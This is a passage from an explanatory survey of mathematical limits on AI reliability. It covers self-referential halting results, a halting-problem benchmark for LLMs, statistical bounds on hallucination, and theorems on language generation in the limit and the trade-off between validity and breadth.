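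The program can stop only after A answers that it will not stop within T steps. If A is accurate, the program therefore does not stop within T steps, whether or not A gives that answer. But if A gave the answer early, the program would stop early and the answer would be false. A must therefore run for almost T steps before it can safely answer. For every T, Panigrahy and Sharan obtain a graph of size T on which an accurate system that runs for at most T − c steps, where c is a fixed number, has to answer "don't know". The proof that no path exists has the same length for every T.

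With T at 10^30, a computer that performs 10^18 steps a second would need about 30,000 years to run that many steps, while a person who trusts the system can find the answer in a few lines of reasoning. This result goes beyond the halting theorem, which places no limit on questions with a fixed number of steps.

Another theorem covers every property to which Rice's theorem applies. It requires that A always finishes, and that running A inside a program does not by itself give the program the property. One such property is harmlessness, meaning that a program never enters any state on a given list of harmful states. A program can run A on itself, enter a harmful state if A outputs "harmless", and otherwise avoid all of them. An accurate A cannot output "harmless" for this program, so the program is harmless. A safety checker of this kind would therefore withhold approval from a harmless program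 that its users could approve themselves.

### Systems that are only calibrated

Panigrahy and Sharan also relax the requirement that the system is never wrong. They consider programs that make random choices, and so stop with some probability. They treat the probability that A answers "halts" as A's estimate of that probability. They call A calibrated if, for every program and input where the estimate is above zero, the true probability of stopping is within 0.25 of it. If A answers "halts" 60% of the time, for example, the program must stop with a probability between 0.35 and 0.85. The same rule applies to "does not halt". A may also abstain every time.

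They prove that for any calibrated system A that always finishes, some program provably stops with probability at least 0.99, yet A always abstains on it. The program runs A on the program's own text many times and compares how often A answers "halts" with how often a fair coin lands heads. It uses a statistical procedure that identifies the more frequent of the two with at most a 1% chance of error. If the procedure picks "halts", the program loops forever. Otherwise it stops.

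| Probability that A answers "halts" | Probability that the program stops | What calibration requires |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | At most 0.01 | Above 0.25 |
| Exactly 0.5 | At most 0.1 | Between 0.25 and 0.75 |
| Above 0 but below 0.5 | At least 0.99 | Below 0.75 |
| 0 | At least 0.99 | Nothing |

Only the last row is possible for a calibrated system, so A never answers "halts". The published proof does not quite establish that A always abstains. Under the definition as written, A could answer "does not halt" about a quarter of the time, because the true probability of not halting is close to zero and the tolerance is 0.25. Either way, A never gives the answer that its users can prove is very likely.

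The definition is much stricter than the usual definition of calibration, which concerns averages. Suppose a system answers "halts" 80% of the time on each of 100 ordinary programs, and 80 of them do halt. Its 80% rate matches the overall result, but each of the other 20 programs has zero probability of halting, so the system violates the definition 20 times. The theorem therefore does not limit a system whose confidence is right only on average, or one that may be wrong on, say, 1% of the questions people ask it.

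### Where the users' advantage comes from

The users' proof assumes that A never errs. Suppose A has wrongly certified a program that runs forever when it receives its own text and the trace of A's mistake. Given the same pair, the Gödel program will also run forever, and the users' conclusion will be false. A million successful tests would not rule out such a mistake. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that trust can be mistaken, but their definition of human-level reasoning refers to "provably correct" solutions, and a proof based on an untested assumption is a weak example of such a solution.

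Users could avoid this weakness by proving that A is accurate, but then A cannot solve every case they can prove. If they proved A's accuracy from the standard axioms of set theory, they could also prove from those axioms that the Gödel program stops. If A solved every case provable from the axioms, it would have to certify its own Gödel program, which no accurate system can do. So if an accurate system solves every case provable from axioms like these, nobody can prove its accuracy from those axioms. Users would need another reason to trust it, such as testing or a proof from stronger axioms.

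Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that human reasoning is limited and error-prone, and say they are not arguing that people are superior to AI. Suppose Anna is never wrong but may stay silent, and someone asks, "Will Anna answer 'no' to this question?" If she answers "no", she is wrong because she did answer "no". If she answers "yes", she is wrong because she didn't. Her friend Ben, who trusts her never to be wrong, can infer that she will stay silent and correctly answer "no". Ben is no cleverer than Anna, and a similar question about him would leave him silent while Anna could answer it. If failing to answer one such question rules out human-level reasoning, Anna doesn't have it either.

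A second program can take Ben's place. Panigrahy and Sharan do not discuss this, but their proof does not require the user to be human. A program B that contains A's text and the assumption that A is accurate can derive that A's Gödel program stops. The theorem therefore separates A from any person or program that reasons about A from outside, rather than machines from people.

A cannot simply assume, as its users do, that it never errs. If it used their reasoning to certify its own Gödel program, its answer would be false, although the same answer from a user is true. For formal systems, the obstacle is Löb's theorem. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains, a system can prove "if this statement is provable in the system, it is true" only when it can already prove the statement itself.

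In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) adapts work by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff to describe a machine that may act only after verifying a certain statement. The machine builds an assistant that searches for proofs in the same formal system, and the assistant reports that it has found one. The machine still cannot conclude that the statement is true, so it has to check the proof line by line, even though the outcome is already known. Its designers could let it act once it has established that a proof exists, which solves this case. But the machine might also prove that each case of a general rule has a proof and still be unable to infer the rule. Weaver shows that no consistent system with ordinary arithmetic can always make that inference.

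Adding a sequence of systems, each of which assumes that whatever the previous one proves is true, extends what the collection can prove. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) attributes the idea of building such sequences to Turing. After infinitely many steps, one can combine all the systems so far and continue. Turing proved that any true statement of the form "this program never stops on this input" becomes provable one step beyond the first infinite sequence. In 1962 Solomon Feferman showed that, with a stronger assumption at each step, such sequences can prove every true statement of arithmetic.

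These results do not provide a way to full coverage. What a sequence proves depends on how someone describes its infinite stages, and different statements need different descriptions. As Pakhomov and colleagues explain, the proofs use specially built descriptions, which people can recognise as describing the intended axioms only if they already know that the statement being proved is true. Feferman also showed that some single paths through the possible sequences eventually prove every arithmetical truth. However, *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) notes that identifying such a path is harder than identifying the truths themselves.

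### Self-reference and ordinary programs

Developers could train a new system A′ to certify A's Gödel program, but Panigrahy and Sharan point out that A′ would have a Gödel program of its own. Retraining could still be worthwhile, because A′ may solve everything A solved and much more, and its users would notice the remaining gap only if someone asked about a program built from A′. They would also need new reasons to trust A′, because evidence that A was accurate does not automatically show that A′ is.

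Panigrahy and Sharan also accept that their results concern worst cases, and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They suggest, more speculatively, that programs that call the AI system examining them may become plausible as systems become more general. For example, a developer might ask a chatbot to check software that uses the same chatbot. But most software of that kind would not ask for a verdict on itself and then do the opposite. When someone does write a program that does this, an accurate system fails to settle it but never has to give a wrong answer.

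*LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on less contrived programs, using 2,328 tasks from a 2025 software-verification competition. The models had to decide whether a C program stops on all inputs, the question in Panigrahy and Sharan's first theorem, or answer "unknown". The scoring strongly favoured caution. A correct "terminates" earned 2 points, "unknown" earned nothing, and a wrong "terminates" lost 32. A correct "does not terminate" earned 1 point only if the model also described an endless run that a separate checking program accepted.

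The researchers took ten answers from a model for each task and recorded "unknown" if the answers conflicted. With this rule, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 3,520 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448, enough for second and third place among the competition's specialised tools. GPT-5's answers conflicted on only 3% of the tasks. The smaller model Qwen3-32B gained much more from the rule. Its score rose from 225 to 2,895, and the share of tasks it left undecided rose from 2% to 23%.

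The models were weaker at supporting their answers. When GPT-5 correctly answered that a program could run forever, the checking program accepted its description of an endless run only 41% of the time. Performance also fell on longer programs. Every task had a known answer, so the collection left out programs whose behaviour nobody has settled. High coverage on these tasks is compatible with Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem, which guarantees only that an accurate system will miss certain programs built from the system itself. Single answers from GPT-5 and Claude were sometimes wrong, so neither model is accurate in the theorem's sense, and the theorem does not explain their mistakes on these tasks.

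## Errors that come from learning from limited data

A language model can get someone's birthday wrong because it has to learn its answers from a finite amount of text, and that text leaves out many facts. This kind of error has nothing to do with undecidable problems, since a simple table could hold every birthday in the world.

Developers train a chatbot in two stages. Pretraining teaches a model to assign probabilities to texts by predicting the next word. Post-training adjusts the model to follow instructions and avoid stating falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining pushes a model towards errors even if every statement in its training text is true.

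### Producing valid text and recognising it

The proof connects two tasks: producing valid text, and judging whether a given text is valid. It starts with a finite set of plausible texts, such as "Mia Holdner's birthday is 1 April". Some of these are valid, and the rest are errors. In the "is it valid?" test, half of the texts come from the same source as the training data, so they are valid, and the other half are errors picked at random. A language model can take this test because it gives every text a probability. It counts as accepting a text if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in the set. The theorem is:

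err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model produces an error when it generates text.
- err_iiv is the share of texts in the test that the model misjudges.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model produces texts that it accepts and how often the training source produces those same texts.

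The factor of two arises whether the model accepts an error or rejects a valid text. The model gives each error it accepts a probability above 1/|E|, but that error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so accepted errors add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. Suppose instead that the model rejects valid texts that make up 30% of the training source, and so 15% of the test. If δ is zero, the model must also produce texts that it rejects 30% of the time. Few of these outputs can be valid, because there are few valid texts and the model gives each rejected one a probability of at most 1/|E|. Nearly all of that 30% must therefore be errors.

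The bound can be very tight. Suppose Mia Holdner's birthday is not in a model's training data, and the model must name a date and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date and gets half of the test wrong. Since it accepts nothing, δ is zero and the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate, 364/365, is the same to two decimal places. But if the model always wrongly answers "1 January", δ is 1 and the bound falls to zero, even though the actual error rate is 100%.

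The bound is also uninformative for true-or-false questions, where |V|/|E| is 1. For multiple-choice questions with one right answer and no option to abstain, Kalai and colleagues prove a version of the bound that does not depend on calibration. They apply it to trigram models, an older type that predicts each word from the previous two. Such a model has to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of" without using the "she" or "he" earlier in the sentence. If both sentences are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time.

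Pretraining tends to make δ small because it adjusts the model to give the training text as high a probability as possible. Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying the probabilities of all accepted texts by a common factor and then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1. If δ were not zero, some small change of this kind would make the model fit the training text better, so a flexible enough model would not have finished training.

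A model can do badly on the test because the facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, or because it represents the pattern poorly. When OpenAI's researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, it answered 2 or 3. Language models receive text in chunks that usually contain several letters, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and found the one D. Better models can remove errors of this kind, but no model can infer an arbitrary fact such as a birthday.

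### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) distinguishes arbitrary facts from systematic ones. A model that has learned how numbers work can tell that 572 is less than 120,523, a systematic fact, without having seen that comparison. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) uses the example of the year a novel came out. That fact is arbitrary because no rule gives the year, so a model has to find it in the training data.

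A method that Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 can estimate how often a model will face an arbitrary fact that its training data left out. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once in the list, the estimated chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is 20%. This is because a bird picked at random from the list has a 20% chance of belonging to a species not found among the other 99, and the next bird is in nearly the same position relative to the 100 already recorded. Statisticians call the probability of meeting something unseen the missing mass.

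Kalai and colleagues apply this estimate to questions with arbitrary answers. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should be wrong on at least about 20% of birthday facts. In their model, each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a list, and the training data may also contain abstentions. With a probability of at least 99%, any learning method satisfies:

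err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question appears with an answer exactly once, and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays, |E| is 364. If s is 20% and δ is zero, the bound is 18.0% with 100 million examples and 7.7% with one million. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is at most 20.1% with 100 million examples, so s is close to the lowest error rate that a calibrated model can guarantee.

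The calibrated method memorises every fact it has seen once, and its errors all concern facts it has never seen. The once-seen facts serve only to estimate how common the unseen ones are. This estimate assumes that users ask about people in proportion to how often the training data mentions them, so a user who asks mostly about obscure people should expect more errors.

The proof in the supplement by Kalai and colleagues relies on the fact that an answer the model never sees cannot influence its training. We can therefore imagine someone drawing that answer at random after training has finished. Whatever the model accepts or rejects, it will then misjudge, on average, half of the test items about unseen questions. Doubling this error rate, as the general theorem allows, gives the missing mass, which is the total probability of the unseen questions.

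Most country capitals appear many times in the training data, so s is near zero and the bound allows a model to get them all right. In practice, models rarely get them wrong. Most real publications also appear repeatedly, in catalogues, reference lists and authors' web pages, yet models have often invented book and article titles. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is a poor model, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

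Kalai and Vempala had proved a similar bound for models that generate statements without a prompt and never abstain. Their main example is trivial posts about who ate what, when, where and why. If half of these appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model would make up about half of the posts it generates. The newer theorem adds prompts and abstentions, so it applies more directly to chatbots.

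### Breaking the calibration

A pretrained model can make few errors despite the bound if δ, which measures its miscalibration, is large. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors. Neither does a system that combines a fixed database of questions and answers with a calculator and abstains on everything else. OpenAI's preprint uses the second example to argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had no post-training. Kalai and colleagues go further and write that models should be poorly calibrated after post-training, because they should not hallucinate.

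δ compares how often the model and the training source produce certain texts. It does not measure confidence in the everyday sense, so a model can have a large δ without being overconfident. Suppose the training source always gives a date of birth, but a model replies "I don't know" whenever it has not seen the date. The model's δ is large, but its stated confidence in the dates it does give may still match how often they are right.

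Some evidence supports the connection between calibration and errors. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports that deliberately making models less calibrated, by shifting probability towards facts they had learned well, reduced hallucination. In OpenAI's multiple-choice tests, GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, and less so afterwards. Kalai and Vempala caution that multiple-choice calibration is not the kind in their theorem.

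A poorly calibrated model can still make errors, as the model that always answers "1 January" shows. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that a model that gives any probability to statements outside its training data will, with high probability, sometimes produce false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data alone does not remove these errors. The proof assumes that true statements are rare among all possible statements and that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. The second assumption is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule and correctly add numbers it has never seen together.

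Post-training can reduce errors on arbitrary facts by teaching a model to abstain, but the model then answers fewer questions. Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining errors partly to tests that reward guessing.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, claim that nobody can eliminate hallucination from language models, whatever their design or training data. They use a diagonal argument:

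1. List the language models in some class, at every stage of their training, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on. List all possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on.
2. Define the correct output for s₀ as something other than what h₀ gives. Define the correct output for s₁ as something that neither h₀ nor h₁ gives, and continue in this way.
3. Model h₅ is then wrong on s₅ and on every later input. In the same way, every model in the list is wrong on infinitely many inputs.

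A program can compute these correct outputs, so the argument does not depend on an undecidable problem. But it works only if we can choose the correct outputs after seeing the models' answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), which presents a version of the proof, acknowledges that the proof assumes a truth defined outside the set of models.

That premise makes the theorem much weaker than the paper's title suggests. For every model, the proof constructs a possible set of correct answers on which the model fails. Real correct answers, such as the capital of France, were not chosen to contradict a model, and the proof does not show that models must fail on them. Xu and colleagues argue that their formal world is part of the real one, but this does not show it either. They also accept that the theorem does not cover models that never answer, or models that get information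 from sources such as databases as well as from training examples.

Xu and colleagues make a stronger argument about tasks that take too long. Listing every string of 100 letters that uses only A and B would mean writing out about 10^30 strings. The correct answer is ordinary, but no real system can produce it, so a reliable system would have to decline the task.

The errors that the diagonal argument shows to be unavoidable may also be extremely rare. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny total probability. Suppose users send input number 1 half the time, number 2 a quarter of the time, number 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that fails on every input after the twentieth fails on infinitely many inputs, but users will see a failure only about once in a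 million questions.

Suzuki and colleagues prove that, whatever the correct answers are, a suitable training method can bring the probability of error as close to zero as desired, provided the training examples are correct, numerous enough, and drawn from the same mix of questions that users ask. The method in the proof memorises every example and returns a blank for any other question. With enough data, the memorised examples will cover almost everything that users ask.

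The number of examples the proof requires grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With only 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10^28 possible strings of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues show that, without assumptions about language, no method can do much better in the worst case. They offer the theorem as a reply to the diagonal argument, not as a way to build a chatbot.

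The theorem is compatible with the bound on once-seen facts. A memoriser fails only on questions it has not seen, so its failure rate is the probability that a question is new to it (the missing mass). This rate shrinks towards zero with unlimited data from a fixed mix of questions, but it can be large for any collection that developers have. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, the share of items that appear exactly once stays constant as the collection grows. However, the memoriser makes no errors if a blank answer counts as an abstention.

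### Conflicts inside a model

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, looks for a limit in how a model combines what it has already learned. The paper treats parts of a neural network as bidders in an auction, each with some knowledge that could shape the answer. Karpowicz proves that, under certain conditions, no way of combining their contributions can have four properties at once:

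- The parts report their knowledge truthfully.
- The answer carries no more confidence than the parts supply.
- Every relevant part contributes.
- The answer is the best that the available knowledge supports.

In the auction version, the parts must hold independent private knowledge and also compete over a fact they all hold. A version based on probability forecasts requires two parts to disagree about the word that actually comes next. A third version, for the transformer networks behind most language models, requires no disagreement, but it depends on how the analyst divides the network into parts. A different division changes the measured excess of confidence even though the output stays the same.

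Karpowicz states that the theorem does not prove that any answer is factually wrong. The paper's example shows how little the theorem restricts reliability. A model has information that two countries were negotiating and that one wanted a trade agreement, but not how the talks ended. It can reply that they were discussing trade and that it has no information about the outcome. Karpowicz objects that users may find this reply unsatisfying, but it contains no error.

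### Limits that depend on the task

Some prompts do not contain enough information to determine the desired output. Subhabrata Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, uses this fact to define a ceiling for each task:

R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the desired output Y before anyone sees the prompt X, and I(X;Y) is how much of that uncertainty the prompt removes. Suppose eight outputs are equally likely and the prompt narrows them to two. The prompt removes two of the three bits of uncertainty, so the ceiling is two thirds. This differs from the maximum accuracy, which is one half because the model still has to choose between two equally likely outputs.

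The proof assumes that the model has no information about the desired output except what the prompt provides, so the model's output cannot carry more information about the desired output than the prompt does, however large the model is. This assumption fits a request for a poem that a particular reader will like, but it fits factual questions less well because a trained model also stores facts. The ceiling is 1 if the right answer to each question is fixed, even for facts the model has never learned. If the facts are treated as uncertain, a model that memorised them in training can exceed the ceiling.

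Majumdar divides the gap below 1 into a part that more context can close and a subjective part that nothing can close. Searching a database or asking the user to clarify an ambiguous request can raise the ceiling. The ceiling is already 1 for arithmetic, formal proofs and fully specified programming tasks, so the theorem does not limit them. On other tasks, the theorem does not force errors, because a system can abstain.

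The paper also derives a limit on how reliable long outputs can be. Suppose that at every step a model has at least a 0.1% chance of adding a word, or part of a word, that makes the output unacceptable, and that nothing it writes later can fix it. After 1,000 steps, the chance of an acceptable output is at most 37%. A model that finds and corrects mistakes in its draft before replying can do better, because the user receives only the corrected version.

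## Why producing every valid output risks producing invalid ones

Even a language model that has learned very little can avoid errors by producing only a few safe outputs. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) describes an extreme case, a model that only writes "I am a language model" and so never hallucinates. Users want validity, meaning that all outputs are correct, but they also want breadth, meaning that the model can produce a large share of the correct outputs. Researchers call a severe lack of breadth mode collapse.

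### Generating a language without identifying it

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) treats the problem as a game between a generator and an adversary. A language here is any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical English sentences. The adversary secretly picks a language, K, from a known list of candidates. It then shows the generator one string of K at a time, in any order, but must eventually show every string. After each one, the generator must output a string it has not yet been shown. It succeeds if, after some finite number of steps, all its further outputs belong to K. The generator gets no feedback on its outputs and never sees examples of invalid strings.

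Whole numbers can stand in for strings, because all that matters is which strings belong to which language. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, use this collection of candidates:

- N: all positive whole numbers
- L₁: the number 1 and all multiples of 100
- L₂: the numbers 1 and 2 and all multiples of 100
- L₃: the numbers 1, 2 and 3 and all multiples of 100, and so on

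No learner can be sure of ever identifying K. The adversary starts with 1 and then lists multiples of 100, as if K were L₁. The learner must eventually guess L₁, or it would fail when K is L₁. The adversary then shows 2 and continues with multiples of 100 until the learner guesses L₂, then shows 3, and so on. Every positive number eventually appears, so K is N, but the learner has guessed wrongly infinitely often. Mark Gold discovered this kind of obstacle in 1967, and in 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which collections avoid it, which few interesting infinite collections do.

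Generating valid numbers is much easier. Every candidate contains all the multiples of 100, so a generator that outputs only unused multiples of 100 produces valid numbers from the first step, whatever K is. But if K is N, the generator never produces the 99% of valid numbers that aren't multiples of 100.

With a richer collection, the part that the generator can safely output keeps shrinking. Suppose each candidate other than N combines the numbers from 1 up to some limit with the multiples of a power of ten (10, 100, 1,000 and so on). Without identifying the right power, the generator can output a multiple of 10, then a multiple of 100, then a multiple of 1,000, and so on. If K contains the multiples of 1,000, every output from the third onwards is valid. But the generator produces at most six of the first million numbers, and the share of N it produces falls towards zero.

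Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general method works for every countable collection, meaning any collection that fits into a numbered list. At step *t*, the generator does the following:

1. Take the first *t* languages on the list and discard any that lacks a string the adversary has already shown.
2. Keep a remaining language only if it lies entirely inside every remaining language that comes before it.
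3. Output a new string from the last language kept.

K has some position on the list. Any earlier language that lacks part of K eventually drops out, because the adversary has to show a string missing from that language. From then on K passes the second step, and every language kept after K lies inside K. Once *t* has also reached K's position, all outputs are valid. The generator never detects this, so it may keep moving to smaller and smaller languages. On some collections its outputs make up a vanishing share of K.

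### The trade-off between validity and breadth

Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether this loss of breadth is necessary, as *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) recounts. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas took up the question by looking at a generator's range, which is everything it could output if training stopped at that moment. They define three goals:

- Exact breadth: the range contains every string of K that the training data left out, and nothing outside K.
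- Approximate breadth: the range lies inside K and misses only finitely many of its strings.
- Unambiguous generation: the range may include invalid strings and omit valid ones, but it differs from K in fewer strings than from any other candidate.

They prove that if no learner can identify the languages in a collection, no generator in a large class can achieve exact breadth. The class includes every generator that writes one token at a time, as large language models do. Generators in this class whose range eventually stops changing cannot achieve the two weaker goals either. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, extended the result on exact breadth to all generators, showing that exact breadth is possible for a countable collection if and only if identification is.

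The collection with multiples of 100 shows why. The adversary first behaves as if K were L₁. Because K may really be L₁, the generator must eventually shrink its range to L₁, which lacks about 99% of all numbers. The adversary then shows 2, waits for the range to shrink to L₂, and continues in the same way forever. K is therefore N, and the range has missed about 99% of it infinitely often. A generator could avoid this by keeping all of N in its range, but if K were L₁, most of that range would be invalid.

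Approximate breadth is sometimes possible when exact breadth is not. Suppose the candidates are N and every set that leaves out exactly one positive number. The generator can include everything except the smallest number it has not yet seen. If K leaves out 7, the smallest unseen number eventually becomes 7 and stays 7, so the range is exactly right. If K is N, the omitted number keeps changing, but the range is never missing more than one number. Kalavasis and colleagues show that this relaxation doesn't help much. The collection of all regular languages, which are described by simple patterns such as "any number of As followed by any number of Bs", does not allow even approximate breadth. And if the range must eventually stop changing, approximate breadth is possible only where exact breadth is.

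The obstacle remains even if the training examples are drawn at random instead of in an order chosen by an adversary, but adding examples of invalid strings removes it. In the collection with multiples of 100, one example labelling 2 as invalid is enough to identify K as L₁. Kalavasis and colleagues show that with both valid and invalid examples, validity and exact breadth are compatible for every countable collection. They see this as evidence for the value of human feedback in post-training. The evidence is fairly weak, because the guarantee assumes an unlimited supply of labelled examples and people can label only a tiny share of possible texts.

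### Measuring breadth as a share

Under approximate breadth, a generator fails if it misses infinitely many strings, even if these are only one in a billion. Kleinberg and Wei measure the share instead. They put the strings of K in a fixed order and consider the set O of all valid strings that the generator outputs during the whole game. The lower density of O is

lim inf (number of the first *n* strings of K that are in O) / *n*, as *n* grows.

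This is the share the generator can maintain, in the limit, however far down the order one looks. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) explains that the order specifies which strings count as early or important.

No generator can guarantee a density above one half, even if it knows K. The adversary can always show the first string that neither side has used, and so take at least half of the first *n* strings. If the generator could output nine strings for every one it is shown, the limit would be 90%.

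Kleinberg and Wei first guaranteed a density of one eighth for every countable collection, then raised this to one half in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025). Their approach relies on deliberate risks, as the collection with multiples of 100 illustrates. When the adversary shows a multiple of 100, the generator outputs the next unused one. When the adversary shows any other number, the generator outputs the number after it, or a slightly larger one if that is taken, although nothing yet shows that this output is valid. If K is N, the adversary and generator work through the numbers together, and the generator outputs about half of them. If K is L₅, the adversary can show only five numbers that are not multiples of 100, so the generator makes at most five errors.

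This does not contradict the trade-off theorem, which concerns what a generator could produce at one moment. Density counts everything the generator outputs over an infinite game in which it keeps learning. Someone who stops training and uses the resulting model depends on its range at that moment. For generators that work from one candidate language at a time, Kleinberg and Wei show that on some collections the candidate can match K exactly infinitely often, but must also shrink to an arbitrarily small share of K infinitely often.

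The guarantee of one half extends to incomplete data. If the adversary shows only a part of K with a density of 60%, the generator can still reach a density of 30%. Invalid strings in the data weaken the guarantee more than missing ones do. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues, 2025) covers the case where invalid examples keep arriving but make up a vanishing share of the data. A generator can still eventually stop making errors, but no method guarantees a positive density for every countable collection. A positive density can be guaranteed again if the examples arrive roughly in order from easy to hard and the invalid ones are rare enough.

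### Gaps, deadlines and error rates

A generator can have a high density and still leave large gaps. Suppose it produces every positive number except 11 numbers starting at 1,024, 12 starting at 2,048, 13 starting at 4,096, and so on, with similar gaps lower down. It misses only about 0.02% of the first million numbers, and its density is 100%, but its gaps grow without limit.

In *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) require a generator to produce a fair share of the valid outputs in every large region. They prove that for some countable collections of languages, every generator that eventually stops making errors must leave arbitrarily large regions almost empty. Language models represent texts as points in space, with similar texts close together, so such a gap would correspond to a neglected topic or style.

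The collection with multiples of 100 does not force such gaps. L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on approach N, but no sequence of candidates approaches L₁ in this way. When the strings lie along a line, gaps become unavoidable only if other languages approach the approaching languages, and so on through infinitely many levels.

*Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) later gave the best achievable local density for every language in every countable collection on a line. This density can take any value from zero to one half, and one generator can achieve the best value for all the candidates at once. In two or more dimensions, a generator that achieves the best value for one candidate may have to fall short of the best value for another. Some long, thin regions in these spaces also contain so few valid strings that even a generator that knows K cannot cover all of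 them well.

*A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) adds deadlines. The string in position *i* of the order counts only if the generator outputs it by step D(*i*), where D is a rule set in advance. The paper describes a collection on which an adversary can hold every generator that eventually stops making errors to a density of zero, however generous the deadlines. The adversary does this by pretending that K is a very sparse language until the deadlines for a long stretch of strings have passed. In the collection with multiples of 100, the same strategy would hold a generator to a density of about 1%.

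Ganju and colleagues prove that a generator can do better if it keeps making occasional errors. It can reach one half on time while its error rate falls towards zero, as long as the deadlines grow faster than in proportion to *i*. A deadline of *i*² steps is long enough, but 10*i* steps is too short. With *i*² steps, the error rate cannot fall faster than in proportion to 1/√*t*, where *t* is the number of steps so far. That suggests an error rate of the order of one in 1,000 after a million steps, though the theorem limits only how quickly the rate can fall. The generator has to keep trying strings that may be invalid because it would miss the deadlines if it waited for the adversary to confirm them.

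Allowing more errors does not always increase breadth, however. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) let a generator make errors forever, up to a stated share of its steps. For countable collections without deadlines, this does not improve the best density, since one half is already possible with finitely many errors. But uncountable collections, which are too large for any numbered list, can produce different results. For any error rate above zero and any density from zero to one half, they construct such a collection where that error rate is the lowest possible and that density is the highest possible, and one generator achieves both. They also describe a collection on which a generator can stop making errors, but no error rate, however high, raises its density above zero.

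These collections matter less in practice than their variety suggests. A program is a finite text, so all the languages that programs can list form a single countable collection, and the guarantee of one half applies to every language in it.

### What carries over to real models

Nobody arranges a chatbot's training data to mislead it for as long as possible. *PAC Learning to Sample* (Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis, 2026) studies a more forgiving setting, in which strings have a fixed length, every valid string is equally likely to appear as an example, and the generator's outputs need only follow nearly the same distribution as the examples. If the permitted difference is 1%, at most 1% of outputs are invalid, and the generator misses at most 1% of the valid strings. This is always possible with enough examples and unlimited computing time. If the collection with multiples of 100 were cut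 off at a million, a handful of random examples would almost certainly be enough to tell N from L₁.

So a small tolerance for error, together with evenly drawn data, removes the trade-off, although the computation may still be impractical. Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis show, under a cryptographic assumption, that for some classes of languages no efficient method exists. Real text is also far from an even sample. Many valid statements appear in it once or never, and this gives rise to the bound on once-seen facts.

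The theorems are hard to apply to any particular model because they describe an infinite game. A generator succeeds if it makes errors for a trillion steps and none afterward, but fails if it continues forever to make one error in every billion outputs. A generator that produces every valid text of up to a thousand pages, but nothing longer, lacks even approximate breadth if there are infinitely many longer valid texts. The trade-off theorem therefore does not predict how often a real model hallucinates or rule out a model that is rarely wrong and produces nearly everything people want.

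Breadth is also different from coverage, the share of questions that a system answers. Someone who asks a chatbot for a proof usually needs one valid proof, not every valid proof. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their game to prompts, which the generator must continue into a valid string. They prove that for every countable collection of candidate languages, a generator can eventually respond correctly to every prompt, provided that each prompt has unlimited valid continuations in every language in the collection. The trade-off between breadth and validity matters more when a user asks for a complete list, such as every drug that interacts with a certain medicine. A system that avoids doubtful entries will leave some interactions out, and one that includes them may list some that don't belong.

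Even with prompts, there is no fixed limit on how many errors the generator can make before it stops making them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example with two candidate languages. Both contain every string that starts with *a*, but strings that start with *b* must have an odd length in one language and an even length in the other. If the first million examples all start with *a*, a generator that receives the prompt *b* can only guess.

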